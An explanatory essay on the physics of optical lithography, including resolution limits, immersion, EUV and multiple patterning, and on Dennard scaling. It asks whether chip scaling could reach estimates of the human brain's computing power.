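# Photolithography limits and whether chip scaling can reach the computing power of a human brain

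## What is the question, and what must one know about chips to follow it?

Photolithography, or optical lithography, is the printing technique that puts circuits on computer chips. A machine shines light through a patterned plate onto a light-sensitive coating on a disc of silicon. The newest machines reflect the light off the plate instead. The resulting pattern in the coating guides the chemical steps that build the circuit. Manufacturers make nearly all chips this way. In *Fab Future* (2008), the lithography specialist Chris Mack put the smallest dimensions on a chip at about 25 micrometres (µm, thousandths of a millimetre) in the industry's early days and close to 25 nanometres (nm, millionths of a millimetre) when he wrote.

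There is a limit to how small a feature light can print, though. In the 1990s that limit looked close, and some writers argued that it would stop computer hardware well short of the human brain unless chips could be made a different way. Others disagreed. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), the philosopher Nick Bostrom estimated that the brain performs between 10^14 and 10^17 operations per second (ops). The fastest supercomputer of December 1997 managed 1.5 × 10^12. To match the brain, computers had to become about 70 times faster on the low estimate and about 70,000 times faster on the high one.

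The pessimistic case, the ceiling argument, runs as follows:

1. Light of a given wavelength, sent through a given lens, has a finest line that it can print.
2. The width of that line fixes how many transistors a chip holds and how fast they switch, and so how many operations the chip performs each second.
3. The brain's information processing amounts to more operations per second than computers made of such chips can deliver.
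4. Hardware therefore stalls below the brain until someone develops a new manufacturing process.

Optics limits how fine a line light can print, but the rest of the argument is looser. Line width is only one of the things that determine how many transistors fit on a chip. In *Lithography and the Future of Moore's Law*, Gordon Moore (1995), a co-founder of Intel, recalled that in 1975 he had credited about half of the industry's progress to larger chips and finer lines together, and the other half to "circuit and device cleverness", such as tighter layouts and less wasted space between components. He thought in 1975 that engineers had already used up most of the cleverness, and for the next twenty years the trend did come from larger chips and finer lines. The argument also moves from what one chip can do to what a computer can do, though a computer can contain thousands of chips. Much also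 depends on what "new manufacturing process" means.

### How a chip is made

A chip starts as a small patch of a wafer, a polished disc, usually 300 mm across, sliced from a bar of very pure silicon. Li (2023), in *6 crucial steps in semiconductor manufacturing*, and the textbook chapter *Overview of Lithography* give much the same sequence from there. The chipmaker deposits a thin film on the wafer. The film may be an insulator, a conductor or a semiconductor, depending on the layer. The chipmaker then adds a layer of resist, a light-sensitive polymer. A machine drops a little liquid resist on the wafer and spins the wafer fast, which flings off the excess and leaves a solid film, typically 0.1 to 2 µm thick.

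The pattern comes from the mask (also called a reticle), which in most machines is a sheet of glass with chromium covering the parts that must block light. The lithography machine aligns the wafer so that the new pattern will line up with the layers already on it, then sends light through the mask and a lens, which in leading machines shrinks the image fourfold. One exposure covers only a small field, so the machine shifts the wafer and exposes again until the wafer is full. In the more common kind of resist, light makes the coating soluble, and a liquid developer washes the exposed areas away, leaving a stencil.

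The next step is etching, in which a gas or a chemical bath removes the film wherever the stencil is open. On some layers the chipmaker instead fires ions (electrically charged atoms) through the openings to change how well the silicon beneath conducts. The chipmaker then removes the leftover resist and repeats the cycle with another film and another mask. One such cycle, for instance, connects finished transistors to their wires. The chipmaker covers the transistors with insulating oxide, prints a pattern of holes in the resist, etches the holes through the oxide and fills them with metal. A modern chip has dozens of layers, and as many as 100 according to *How microchips are made* by ASML, a Dutch company that builds lithography machines. All the layers have to line up to within nanometres. Chipmakers use the most advanced machines only for the layers with the smallest features.

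The great advantage of this method is that it prints everything in the field at once, or in one quick sweep. *Overview of Lithography* calculates that a single exposure of memory chips images more than 256 billion contact holes in about a tenth of a second. Any rival method that draws features one after another therefore has a large speed disadvantage to overcome.

### What a transistor does, and why smaller is better

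The light prints mostly transistors and the wires between them. A transistor is an electrical switch with two contacts, the source and the drain, and a gate between them. A voltage on the gate turns the switch on, which lets current run between the contacts. A few transistors wired together can compute a simple logical function such as "and", and thousands can add or multiply numbers.

If engineers shrink every length on a chip by 30 percent, each transistor takes up about half the area (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49), so twice as many fit. Smaller transistors also switched faster and used less power, at least in the decades Moore described. Mack notes that the cost of printing a square centimetre of silicon stayed roughly constant over the industry's history, so each doubling of density roughly halved the cost of a transistor. Moore said that "by making things smaller, everything gets better simultaneously."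 His example was a memory chip with over four million transistors, which in 1995 cost less than a single transistor had in 1960.

### Three readings of Moore's law

People call this long run of improvement Moore's law, but they use the name for different things. Moore remarked that it had come to cover almost anything in the industry that makes a straight line on a logarithmic plot.

The original version of Moore's law counts components per chip. In 1965 Moore had data for chips with up to 50 or 60 components. He saw the count doubling every year and projected that it would reach about 64,000 in ten years. In 1975 he slowed the forecast to a doubling every two years. Bostrom starts from a second version, in which processor speed doubles every eighteen months. A third version measures how much computing a dollar buys, adjusted for inflation. Bostrom recommends this one in a note because he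 thinks computing power might one day grow by means other than smaller transistors.

While density and speed rose together, nobody had to choose which one to measure. We have to choose when we argue about a ceiling, because a limit on printing directly limits only the number of components. Speed and computing per dollar can still improve after lines stop shrinking. The roboticist Rodney Brooks describes some of the ways in *The End of Moore's Law*, written around the start of 2017. Designers put several processors, or cores, on one chip. They build graphics processors (GPUs), which do little besides add and multiply streams of numbers but do it very well. Google made chips that save power on neural networks by keeping fewer digits of each number. Once a factory has paid off its machines, it can also keep making the same chip and sell it for less.

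Density might also go on rising while the price of each transistor stops falling. In 1995, Moore was increasingly worried about cost, because a piece of production equipment that had cost about $12,000 in 1968 was heading for $12 million.

Brooks objects that counting cores and GPUs as Moore's law changes the definition too much. He has a point about the name, but his observation that extra cores do not speed up a simple program is more useful for the brain question. One cannot simply spread a single program across several processors, so total operations are a fair measure only for work that splits into many parts. Bostrom thought brain-like computation was highly parallel work of this kind, and if he was right, it is legitimate to add up the operations of many cores or chips here.

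### Node names and real dimensions

Chipmakers sell each generation of their technology, or process node, under a name that looks like a length and used to be one. *The Node Is Nonsense*, by the journalist Samuel K. Moore, traces the names to two dimensions that were about equal for a long time, the gate length and the metal half-pitch. The gate length is the distance from a transistor's source to its drain, and the metal half-pitch is half the distance from the start of one wire to the start of the next.

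Node names stopped matching gate lengths in the mid-1990s, when chipmakers began to shorten gates faster than everything else. Transistors of the 130 nm node had 70 nm gates. At Intel's 22 nm node, in 2011, the gates were 26 nm long, the half-pitch was 40 nm, and the upright fins of silicon that carry the current were 8 nm wide. The "5 nm" chips of 2020 had a finest wire pitch of 36 nm. The IRDS, an industry roadmap quoted in EDACafe (2020), pointed out that this was an 18 nm generation by the old definition.

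A current example is Intel's 18A process, which Intel (2026) describes as in high-volume manufacturing. Tom's Hardware's *Intel details 18A process technology* (2025) labels it "1.8nm-class". Neighbouring gates on an 18A chip are 50 nm apart, according to Intel. The finest wires repeat every 32 nm, according to Tom's Hardware, so the half-pitch is 16 nm, about nine times the length in the name. Intel's previous process, Intel 3, had slightly finer wires, with a pitch of 30 nm, yet 18A fits about 30 percent more circuitry into the same area. Part of that gain came from moving the power supply wires to the back of the chip, so Moore's "cleverness" is again a source of density.

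The half-pitch of the "5 nm" node was more than 15 nm, so reasoning from node names leads to mistakes. Brooks, for example, took 5 nm features to be about 20 silicon atoms wide and concluded that there was almost nothing left to halve. Some parts of a transistor, such as the fins, are only a few nanometres across, but the optical limit applies to the spacing of a repeating pattern, so half-pitch is the relevant measure.

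### What counts as a new manufacturing process

Writers who said that chipmakers would need a new process had quite different things in mind.

The mildest change is to use light of a shorter wavelength while keeping the mask, the projected image and the resist. The industry had already done this more than once by 2008, when the best machines used ultraviolet light of 193 nm and Mack saw only one shorter wavelength still under consideration, extreme ultraviolet (EUV) at 13.5 nm. EUV counts as this kind of change because its machines still project the image of a mask onto a coated wafer. Mack called it radically new, which is fair as engineering, since the machines need mirrors instead of lenses and a quite different light source.

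A larger departure is to print without projected light. A beam of electrons or ions can write a pattern directly onto the wafer. In nanoimprint, a stamp presses the pattern into a soft layer. X-rays can cast the shadow of a mask that touches the wafer or sits just above it, with no lens in between. This X-ray method is easy to confuse with EUV, which Bostrom, following a usage of the time, also calls "soft x-rays". The difference is that EUV uses optics to project an image of the mask. Physics Today's *Top down nanomanufacturing* places such methods on a scale from fast processes like the letterpress to sharp tips that can build structures from individual atoms. Their usual problem is low throughput. Bostrom expected electron-beam writing to work but to be slow and therefore expensive, and he suggested saving it for the few gates where speed matters most.

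The most radical proposal is to grow or assemble devices from molecules instead of printing them. MIT Technology Review's *It's a Small, Small, Small, Small World* describes this as molecular manufacturing, in which computer hardware can shrink to molecule-sized switches and wires if every atom is put in the right place. A 1996 review from the research organisation MITRE covered a range of designs for computers on that scale, including mechanical and chemical ones.

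The strength of the ceiling claim depends heavily on which of these its author meant. If new light was enough, chipmakers could get past the ceiling by doing more of what they had always done, and the predicted stall might be only a delay. If only molecular construction would do, hardware progress had to wait for a technology that nobody had.

### Which computer has to match the brain

The easiest target is a single supercomputer that matches the brain in ops. Its builders can make up for weak chips by buying more, so money limits them first. Bostrom mentions a machine of 3 × 10^12 ops that the US government had ordered for $94 million. At that price, 10^14 ops would have cost about $3 billion and 10^17 ops about $3 trillion.

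A cheap machine with the same capacity is harder to achieve, and the dollar version of Moore's law is the relevant one here. Bostrom distinguished between the two targets. He thought artificial intelligence researchers might wait up to ten years for machines of that capacity after the best supercomputers reached the brain's level.

Matching the brain's computing power on the roughly 20 watts the brain uses is even harder. That is less than an old-fashioned light bulb draws. Adding chips does not help, because each one uses additional energy. A 20-watt machine would have to perform 5 × 10^12 operations per joule to match the low estimate of the brain's computing power, and 5 × 10^15 to match the high one.

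## What sets the smallest feature that light can print?

Light spreads out as it passes through the openings in a mask, an effect called diffraction, and finer patterns spread it more widely. A lens can collect light only within a certain range of angles, so it loses some of the light from a fine pattern. If the pattern is fine enough, the lens loses so much light that no image forms on the wafer.

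### From diffraction to the half-pitch formula

The simplest pattern to work with is a grating, a row of identical parallel slits. It is also a fair model of the densest parts of a chip, such as rows of wires or memory cells. Its pitch, p, is the distance from one slit to the next. (Because the lens shrinks the mask's image, p and the angles below are the ones that apply at the wafer.)

Suppose that light of wavelength λ hits the grating head-on. Waves that leave two neighbouring slits at an angle α travel distances that differ by p × sin α. When the difference is a whole number of wavelengths, the waves from all the slits are in step and reinforce each other. At other angles they largely cancel. The light therefore leaves the grating as a handful of separate beams, the diffraction orders. Ronse (2006), in *Optical lithography*, gives their directions as

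sin α = m × λ / p, with m = 0, ±1, ±2 and so on.

The zero order goes straight ahead, and the others leave on either side of it. With 193 nm light, the first orders leave at about 29 degrees when the pitch is 400 nm and about 51 degrees when it is 250 nm.

The lens brings the orders back together on the wafer. A single order is a plane wave that lights the resist evenly, so it prints no pattern. Two orders interfere, producing bright stripes where their crests coincide and dark stripes where crests meet troughs. The lens must therefore collect at least two orders to form an image. Higher orders would make the edges of the stripes crisper, but the resist's sharp response to light makes up for their absence, according to the lecture notes in nanoHUB's *Nanometer Scale Patterning and Processing* (2016).

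The numerical aperture (NA) measures the range of angles that a lens can handle. It equals n × sin θ, where θ is the steepest angle at which light converges on the wafer and n is the refractive index of whatever fills the gap above the wafer (about 1 for air). With head-on light, the zero order passes through the middle of the lens and the two first orders pass on either side. At the smallest printable pitch p, the first orders pass through the edge of the lens, so λ/p = NA. The smallest pitch is therefore λ/NA, and the half-pitch is 0.5 × λ/NA. The textbook pages *Depth of Focus* derive the limit this way.

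Chipmakers can print a smaller pitch by tilting the light. At the right angle, the zero order enters at one edge of the lens and one of the first orders enters at the opposite edge. The other first order misses the lens, but two orders are enough. They are then separated by the full width of the lens instead of half, so λ/p can be as large as 2 × NA. The smallest pitch falls to λ/(2 × NA), and the half-pitch to 0.25 × λ/NA. The nanoHUB notes trace this result to the nineteenth-century physicist Ernst Abbe.

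Lithographers fold both cases, and everything in between, into one formula for the half-pitch R:

R = k1 × λ / NA

The factor k1 measures how well the process uses the optics. For equal lines and spaces printed in a single exposure, k1 cannot go below 0.25, because the two beams that form the pattern can be no farther apart than opposite edges of the lens. ASML, which writes the formula as *CD = k1 • λ / NA*, also gives 0.25 as the physical limit for k1.

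The industry calls this formula the Rayleigh criterion. Lord Rayleigh's original criterion was that two points of light are just distinguishable at a separation of 0.61 × λ/NA. The textbook *Imaging of Extended Objects with Finite Sources* calls that a heuristic, since what counts as distinguishable depends on the recording medium. The floor of 0.25 is stricter than the name suggests. Even a better resist cannot print a grating below it, because the light reaching the resist contains no stripes.

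### Why a wider lens needs a flatter wafer

An image is sharp only near one height, and the wafer has to sit within a narrow range around it. The formula for this range is

depth of focus = k2 × λ / NA²

*Recent Trends in Optical Lithography* (Rothschild, Bloomstein and colleagues, MIT Lincoln Laboratory, 2003) put k2 at about 0.7 for advanced devices of the time.

The square of the NA comes from geometry. With head-on light, the zero order comes straight down onto the wafer and the first orders slant in. If the wafer is too low by a distance δ, the vertical and slanting paths change by different amounts. The difference is δ × (1 − cos θ), or roughly ½ × δ × sin²θ when the angle is small. Once it reaches a quarter of a wavelength, the zero order no longer interferes with the first orders and the stripes vanish. Steep beams reach this limit at a much smaller δ than shallow beams do.

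When ASML raised the NA of its EUV machines from 0.33 to 0.55, the smallest half-pitch fell by a factor of 1.7, but the depth of focus fell by a factor of 2.8, from about 87 nm to about 31 nm with k2 at 0.7. Shortening the wavelength gives the same resolution with a smaller loss of depth of focus. Halving λ halves the depth of focus, whereas doubling the NA cuts it to a quarter.

According to *Depth of Focus*, the formula holds only for small apertures and for dense patterns at the resolution limit. At an NA of 0.93 in air, the exact expression gives a mismatch almost 50% larger than the approximation does, so the real depth of focus is smaller than the formula gives.

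Chipmakers manage with little depth of focus partly by polishing the wafer flat between layers, according to journalist Hank Hogan's article on the future of optical lithography. They can also broaden the laser's range of wavelengths slightly. The lens focuses each wavelength at a slightly different height, which keeps the image usable over a deeper range but slightly reduces contrast (La Fontaine, 2010, *Lasers and Moore's Law*).

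### Shorter wavelengths

Chipmakers can change three quantities in the formula, and Ronse writes that they change the wavelength last. They first try to lower k1 on the machines they have, then buy machines with a larger NA. A new wavelength requires new light sources, resists and lens materials, and easily takes five to ten years to mature.

Shorter wavelengths let the same lens print a finer grating because the angle of the first diffraction order depends on λ/p, the wavelength divided by the grating's pitch. As the wavelength shrinks, this angle gets smaller, so the lens can capture the first order from a finer grating. Early projection machines used mercury lamps at 436 nm and later 365 nm. Later machines used krypton fluoride (KrF) lasers at 248 nm and argon fluoride (ArF) lasers at 193 nm. EUV machines use 13.5 nm light.

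Each move to a shorter wavelength caused problems with materials. Few glasses suit wavelengths below 365 nm, so lens designers could not correct colour errors as well and needed lasers whose light is very nearly a single wavelength. The older resists absorbed too much light at 248 nm, and the first 248 nm sources were dim. Chemists responded with resists in which light releases a proton, which changes the solubility of thousands of polymer units while the wafer bakes. This process, called chemical amplification, made resists about ten times as sensitive.

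Nearly everything absorbs light at 13.5 nm, including air and glass. EUV machines therefore work in a vacuum and use mirrors, each with over 100 thin layers, as ASML's *Lenses and mirrors* describes. According to La Fontaine, each mirror reflects about 70 percent of the light, and the light is reflected more than 11 times, so less than 2 percent reaches the wafer. Each EUV photon also carries far more energy, so a given dose contains fewer photons and random variation matters more.

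Mirrors also make a large NA harder to achieve. The wavelength fell by a factor of 14 between 193 nm light and EUV, but the NA fell from 1.35 to 0.33, so EUV prints features only about 3.5 times smaller at equal k1. With an NA of 0.55, the features are nearly six times smaller.

### Larger apertures, and water

A lens with a larger NA collects diffraction orders at steeper angles, but it also needs more glass and finer polishing. According to Ronse, the amount of glass grew exponentially with NA until designers introduced lens elements with non-spherical surfaces. ASML's largest lens systems are still more than 1.2 metres tall and weigh over a tonne.

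In air the NA cannot exceed 1, because sin θ cannot. The best dry lenses for 193 nm reached 0.93. Filling the gap between the lens and the wafer with water raises this limit. Mack (2004) explains in *Got a Litho Question?* that n × sin θ stays constant as light crosses from one flat layer into the next, so the layer with the lowest refractive index sets the largest possible NA. That layer is air in a dry machine and water in an immersion machine. Water's index at 193 nm is about 1.44. Mack expected a practical maximum NA of 1.3 to 1.35, and ASML's machines reached 1.35.

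One can also think of water as shortening the light's wavelength, from 193 nm in air to about 134 nm. That is a bigger improvement than the 157 nm laser then in development would have given, and Ronse gives it as the main reason the industry dropped that laser. A liquid with a higher refractive index would raise the limit again, but not by much, because the calcium fluoride in the lens has an index of only 1.50. Mack said he would not bet on getting past that.

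### Getting closer to the floor

The remaining techniques lower k1. One is off-axis illumination, the tilted light of Abbe's derivation. The simplest kind, a dipole, lights the mask from two opposite directions and can in theory lower k1 to 0.25. Mack put the practical limit at about 0.28, because the two spots of light must have some size. A dipole prints fine lines in only one orientation. A quadrupole, with four spots, prints both vertical and horizontal lines, but its geometry makes the smallest pitch √2 times that of a dipole. Its lowest k1 is therefore 0.35 in theory and about 0.39 in practice.

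Tilted light can also keep the stripes sharp when the wafer's height changes. If the two orders arrive at equal angles on either side of the vertical, the change alters both paths equally. These gains go mainly to dense lines. Isolated lines benefit much less, some intermediate pitches print worse than before, and a quadrupole degrades diagonal lines, so off-axis illumination is most useful for regular patterns such as those in memory chips.

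A phase-shift mask gets the same gain from the mask instead of the lamp. In the strongest form, every second opening delays the light by half a wavelength, which mask makers can achieve by etching the glass to a precise depth. *Subwavelength Optical Lithography with Phase-Shift Photomasks*, by Fritze, Tyrrell and colleagues, gives this depth as λ/(2(n − 1)), or about 244 nm of quartz for 248 nm light. Light from neighbouring openings then cancels where it overlaps and leaves a dark line, whereas with an ordinary mask it would add up and blur the gap.

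Light from the delayed and undelayed openings cancels in the straight-ahead direction, so there is no zero order. The delays repeat only at every second opening, which makes the effective pitch 2p and reduces the angle of the first orders to sin α = λ/(2p). The lens must capture both first orders, so the smallest pitch is again λ/(2 × NA).

Alternating the delays is easy in a row of memory cells. In an irregular circuit, three openings may all neighbour one another, and two of them must then have the same phase. Defects in the etched glass are also hard to find and repair. Ronse reports that chipmakers more often used a milder version, in which the dark parts of the mask let through a little light with the opposite phase. This version sharpens edges less but works with any layout.

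Optical proximity correction changes the shapes on the mask to compensate for distortions in the printed image. Because the lens discards the higher diffraction orders, it rounds off corners, shortens the ends of lines, and prints an isolated line at a different width from an identical line in a dense pattern. Engineers add small squares at corners, widen line ends into hammerheads, and place bars next to isolated lines. The bars are too thin to print but make the line's surroundings resemble a dense pattern. Early software looked up each correction in a table. Later programs simulate the printed result, adjust the mask and repeat until the simulation matches the design, which can take a whole night. These corrections don't lower the k1 floor of 0.25, but they make circuits usable at values of k1 where the uncorrected image would be too distorted.

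*Depth of Focus* describes how small errors in the mask grow in the printed image as features approach the smallest printable size, so both the mask and the exposure need tighter control.

### More than one exposure

Multiple patterning overcomes the resolution limit of a single exposure by splitting a layer's lines between two or more exposures. With two exposures, each prints every second line at a pitch the optics can resolve, and the combined layer has half that pitch. The electrical engineer Eli Yablonovitch told Hogan that a double exposure "is equivalent to cutting the wavelength in half."

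Chipmakers who print one set of lines between another have to fix the first pattern before they print the second. Near the smallest printable pitch, the image of a grating is a smooth wave of brightness. If a machine exposes the same resist twice and shifts the image by half a pitch in between, the bright parts of one image fill in the dark parts of the other, and the resist receives the same total exposure everywhere. Chipmakers can fix the first pattern by etching it into the layer below or by making the first resist immune to further processing. Fritze and colleagues did the latter in a related method for printing lines in two directions. They baked the first set of resist lines, coated a second layer of resist on top, and printed the second set in that layer.

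Another variety needs only one fine exposure. The chipmaker prints a set of lines, coats them with a thin film and etches the film until it remains only on the lines' sides. Removing the original lines leaves two thin walls, or spacers, for each line. Repeating the process once divides the original pitch by four.

Optics does not limit how many times this can be done, but each extra exposure requires another mask and another pass through an expensive machine. Tony Yen of the industry consortium Sematech raised both objections in Hogan's article. The exposures must also line up very precisely, since a shift between them makes the gaps alternately too wide and too narrow.

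### Half-pitches in numbers

The table applies R = k1 × λ/NA to single exposures, first with k1 at its theoretical minimum and then with a k1 that was realistic for the machines listed.

| Light | NA | Half-pitch at k1 = 0.25 | Realistic k1 | Half-pitch at that k1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury lamp, 436 nm | 0.28 | 389 nm | about 1 | 1,560 nm |
| Mercury lamp, 365 nm | 0.60 | 152 nm | 0.46 | 280 nm |
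| KrF laser, 248 nm | 0.75 | 83 nm | 0.40 | 132 nm |
| ArF laser, 193 nm, dry | 0.75 | 64 nm | 0.39 | 100 nm |
| ArF laser, 193 nm, dry | 0.93 | 52 nm | 0.39 | 81 nm |
| ArF laser, 193 nm, water | 1.35 | 36 nm | 0.28 | 40 nm |
| EUV, 13.5 nm | 0.33 | 10 nm | 0.39 | 16 nm |
| EUV, 13.5 nm | 0.55 | 6 nm | 0.39 | 10 nm |

The realistic values vary in quality. La Fontaine gives the k1 of about 1 for the first machines. For 365 nm, ASML's *Light and lasers* reports features of 280 nm, and the table assumes a lens with an NA of 0.60. Rothschild and colleagues gave 0.4 for advanced devices in 2003, which fits the 130 nm dense features then in mass production. The 100 nm figure is for an ASML machine described in Semiconductor Digest's *Industry's problems, solutions exposed at lithography's annual showcase* (2001). The next two rows use Mack's practical limits, for a quadrupole in the dry machine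 and a dipole in the one with water. For the first EUV row, the table calculates k1 from the 16 nm half-pitch of the finest wires on Intel's 18A chips, assuming a single exposure at NA 0.33 prints them. The last row assumes the same k1.

The 36 nm figure for 193 nm light has become standard. *Analysis of Lithography Based Approaches In development of Semi Conductors* (2015) derives it from the same numbers and notes that a larger NA would require fluids and lens materials that did not exist.

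For EUV, an NA of 1 would give a half-pitch of 3.4 nm, a quarter of the wavelength. Giannopoulos, Mochi and colleagues (2024) came fairly close to this without a projection lens. In *Extreme ultraviolet lithography reaches 5 nm resolution*, they printed lines and spaces of 5 nm by using mirrors to make EUV beams interfere directly on the resist. A lens would need an NA of about 0.68 to do the same. Interference alone produces regular patterns rather than circuits, so the experiment tested how finely the light and the resist can print.

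### Why the wavelength is not the limit

The smallest feature that light can print may be smaller or larger than the wavelength, because the half-pitch is the wavelength multiplied by k1/NA. In a 193 nm machine with water, k1/NA can be as low as 0.19, so the lines can be less than a fifth of a wavelength wide. Rothschild and colleagues estimate that printed features first became smaller than the wavelength around 1996. In the table's EUV row for NA 0.33, however, k1/NA is about 1.2, so the printed half-pitch of 16 nm is larger than the wavelength.

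The resolution limit applies only to the pitch of a dense pattern printed in one exposure. Chipmakers can use several exposures to give a layer a finer pitch, and a single line can be much narrower than the half-pitch.

Fritze's group at Lincoln Laboratory demonstrated the difference between line width and pitch with 248 nm light. They used a chromium-free phase-shift mask, in which each step in the glass produces one dark line, and then a second mask to erase the unwanted lines. The exposure dose, rather than the size of the mask feature, determined the line width. By changing the dose and trimming the lines further during etching, they made transistor gates 90, 25 and 9 nm long with the same mask. The shortest gate was less than 4 percent of the wavelength.

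However, the same group's densest grating had a pitch of 212 nm. With their lens of NA 0.65, that corresponds to a k1 of 0.28, close to the minimum. The technique that let them make a single line almost arbitrarily thin could not bring neighbouring lines closer together.

In Hogan's article, Yablonovitch said that people had misinterpreted the Rayleigh criterion, which limits density and not line width. *Imaging of Extended Objects with Finite Sources* makes a similar distinction between the minimum half-pitch, which determines how densely transistors fit together, and the smallest width of an individual feature, which is related to how fast a transistor switches. The ceiling argument, in which the finest printable line fixes both the number of transistors and their speed, conflates the two. Optics limits how closely features can be spaced in one exposure, but it sets no comparable limit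 on how short a gate can be. However, the Lincoln Laboratory transistors performed worse at gate lengths of 50 nm and below, which Fritze and colleagues attributed to a design that they had not optimised for those lengths.

### An estimate from 2001

Even people who knew the formula well could get the limit wrong. At the SPIE microlithography symposium that ended on 2 March 2001, Texas Instruments vice president Dennis Buss told lithographers that a k1 of 0.25 was a natural but difficult limit, according to Semiconductor Digest. He said it implied smallest features of 70 nm for 193 nm light and 50 nm for 157 nm light.

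Buss had the right k1. The magazine does not mention the NA behind his figures, but it follows from the formula:

- for 193 nm light, NA = 0.25 × 193 / 70, or about 0.69
- for 157 nm light, NA = 0.25 × 157 / 50, or about 0.79

These were ordinary lenses for the time. ASML presented its 193 nm machine with an NA of 0.75 at the same symposium. That NA gives 64 nm for 193 nm light and 52 nm for 157 nm light, so Buss may have started from such a lens and rounded. Either way, he treated the aperture as nearly fixed, but dry lenses later reached 0.93, which lowers the floor for 193 nm light to 52 nm, almost what he expected from 157 nm light. Immersion in water lowers it to 36 nm, about half his figure for 193 nm light. Immersion was already a plausible idea in 2001, since Rothschild's group at Lincoln Laboratory had begun to explore it the year before.

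Rothschild, Goodman and colleagues (1992) had earlier made an even more cautious forecast in *Photolithography at 193 nm*. They expected 193 nm light to print 250 nm features in volume production with conventional masks and 180 nm features with phase-shift masks. They were predicting what factories would do, not calculating a physical limit, so comparing their figures with 36 nm is a little unfair. Still, a reader in the 1990s who took 180 nm as the limit would have been wrong by a factor of five.

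Buss thought the industry had a worse problem than printing, because he expected transistors to stop behaving like good switches. He warned of disruptions even if lithography could reach 20 nm. He thought chipmakers would need a next-generation printing technique at 34 nm. A single exposure with 193 nm light and water can't quite print features that small, but adding a second exposure makes much smaller ones possible.

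## How much computing power does each new process step add?

Finer lines add computing power only if the smaller transistors still work well as switches. They did through the 1990s, and each new process made chips both denser and faster. Robert Dennard and his colleagues had explained in 1974 why this should happen. In 2001, Buss doubted that smaller transistors would keep working well as switches for much longer.

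### The classical gain

Their rule, Dennard scaling, applies when engineers shrink every length in a transistor by a factor s and lower the voltage by the same factor. The National Research Council's *Dennard Scaling and Implications* (2012) gives 1.4 as the typical value of s for one generation. Four things follow:

- **Density.** Each transistor takes up 1/s² of its old area, so s² times as many fit.
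- **Speed.** To switch, a transistor has to move some electric charge. The charge equals the voltage times the capacitance, which is the charge that the next gate and its wires hold per volt. Voltage and capacitance both fall by s, so the charge falls by s². The current that moves it falls only by s, so switching takes 1/s of the time.
- **Energy.** The energy of one switch is proportional to the capacitance times the square of the voltage, so it falls by s³.
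- **Power per area.** There are s² times as many transistors, each switches s times as often, and each switch uses 1/s³ of the energy. The product is 1, so the chip gets no hotter.

A chip of fixed area therefore does s² × s = s³ times as much computing. If s is 1.4, that is about 2 × 1.4 = 2.8 times as much for the same power.

The factor of two from density assumes that all the extra transistors do useful work, but in a single processor they mostly don't. According to a rule of thumb named after Fred Pollack of Intel, a processor core with twice the transistors is only about 1.4 times as fast. To get the full gain, designers have to use the extra transistors for more cores, and the program has to split into parts that can run at the same time. In *The Limits of Chip Technology*, Lindsay (1993) doubted that enough software would split up this way to give another tenfold gain, and so expected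 progress for the rest of the 1990s to come mainly from faster transistors. If Bostrom was right that brain-like computation is highly parallel, the full factor of 2.8 applies here.

### Two processors that moved to a finer process

Intel's Pentium II is a convenient test of the rule because Intel moved the same design, with about 7.5 million transistors, from a 0.35 µm process to a 0.25 µm one. This shrank its dimensions by a factor of 1.4, and Intel lowered the voltage by the same factor. The table compares the fastest version on each process, using Intel's *The Pentium II Processor Fact Sheet* (1999). The areas are calculated from the listed side lengths, and the power is the listed voltage times the maximum current.

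| | 0.35 µm | 0.25 µm | Actual change | Dennard scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voltage | 2.8 V | 2.0 V | ÷ 1.4 | ÷ 1.4 |
| Chip area | 202 mm² | 131 mm² | ÷ 1.55 | ÷ 1.96 |
| Clock rate | 300 MHz | 450 MHz | × 1.5 | × 1.4 |
| Power | 40 W | 27 W | ÷ 1.5 | ÷ 1.96 |
| Power per mm² | 0.20 W | 0.20 W | none | none |

Computing per square millimetre rose by a factor of 2.3 (1.55 × 1.5), compared with 2.7 under the rule when s is exactly 1.4. Power use per square millimetre hardly changed, as the rule predicts.

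The chip shrank less than expected because some parts of a chip, such as the pads that connect it to the outside, don't shrink along with the transistors. *Pentium is First CPU to Reach 0.35 Micron* describes an extreme case, a 120 MHz Pentium that stayed the same size because Intel shrank the core circuitry but kept the old ring of pads around it.

The speed figure should also be treated with caution. The first 0.25 µm chips ran at only 333 MHz, and Intel took a while to reach 450 MHz on the same process. The "0.35 µm" chip may also not have been purely 0.35 µm. Before the chip's release, *Intel's Geography Lesson* (1996) predicted that it would combine 0.28 µm transistors with wires at the older 0.35 µm spacing.

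The original Pentium moved from 0.8 to 0.6 µm, a shrink by a factor of 1.33. *Intel Extends 486, Pentium Families* (Gwennap, 1994) reports that the chip's area fell from 294 to 163 mm² and its top clock rate rose from 66 to 100 MHz. Computing per square millimetre therefore rose by a factor of 2.7, more than the 2.4 predicted by the rule. Part of the extra gain came from a fourth layer of metal wiring, which saved about 10 percent of the area without finer printing.

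The Intel engineer Shekhar Borkar found in *Design Challenges of Technology Scaling* (1999) that the clock rates of Intel's processors had doubled with each generation. Dennard scaling alone would have raised them by 43 percent, but designers also used faster circuits and put fewer logic steps into each clock cycle. Doubling the clock rate raises power per area, and therefore heat, by a factor of about 1.4 per generation, even when the voltage falls as Dennard scaling requires.

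### Why clock rates stopped rising

Dennard scaling requires lowering the voltage at every step, which chipmakers did not always do. In the late 1980s and early 1990s they kept the supply at 5 volts so that new chips would work with existing systems. They followed Dennard scaling fully for only about a decade, until the early 2000s.

Leakage stopped them. A transistor turns on when its gate voltage passes a certain threshold. If engineers lower the supply voltage but not the threshold, little voltage is left to drive the current, and the transistor slows down. They therefore have to lower the threshold too. But a transistor still leaks some current below its threshold, and this leakage grows exponentially as the threshold falls. How steeply it grows depends mainly on temperature, and making the transistor smaller does not help.

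Borkar calculated how leakage would grow if engineers lowered the threshold voltage by 15 percent per generation, starting from 450 millivolts in a 0.25 µm process. The first cut would be about 68 millivolts. In a chip at 100 °C, leakage grows tenfold for every 100 millivolts cut from the threshold, so this cut multiplies it by almost five. The total width of all the transistors on the chip also grows by half, which brings the leakage current to 7.5 times its old value. Because the supply voltage is lower, the power lost to leakage rises about fivefold. Over three generations, from 0.25 to 0.1 µm, that loss grows by a factor of 125, while the power that does useful work stays the same.

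A second leak was through the oxide layer that insulates the gate. Lindsay noted that if the existing trend continued, this layer would be about one atom thick by 2010, and electrons pass through insulators much thicker than that. Chipmakers eventually switched to other insulating materials that work in thicker layers, but the leakage below the threshold voltage remained.

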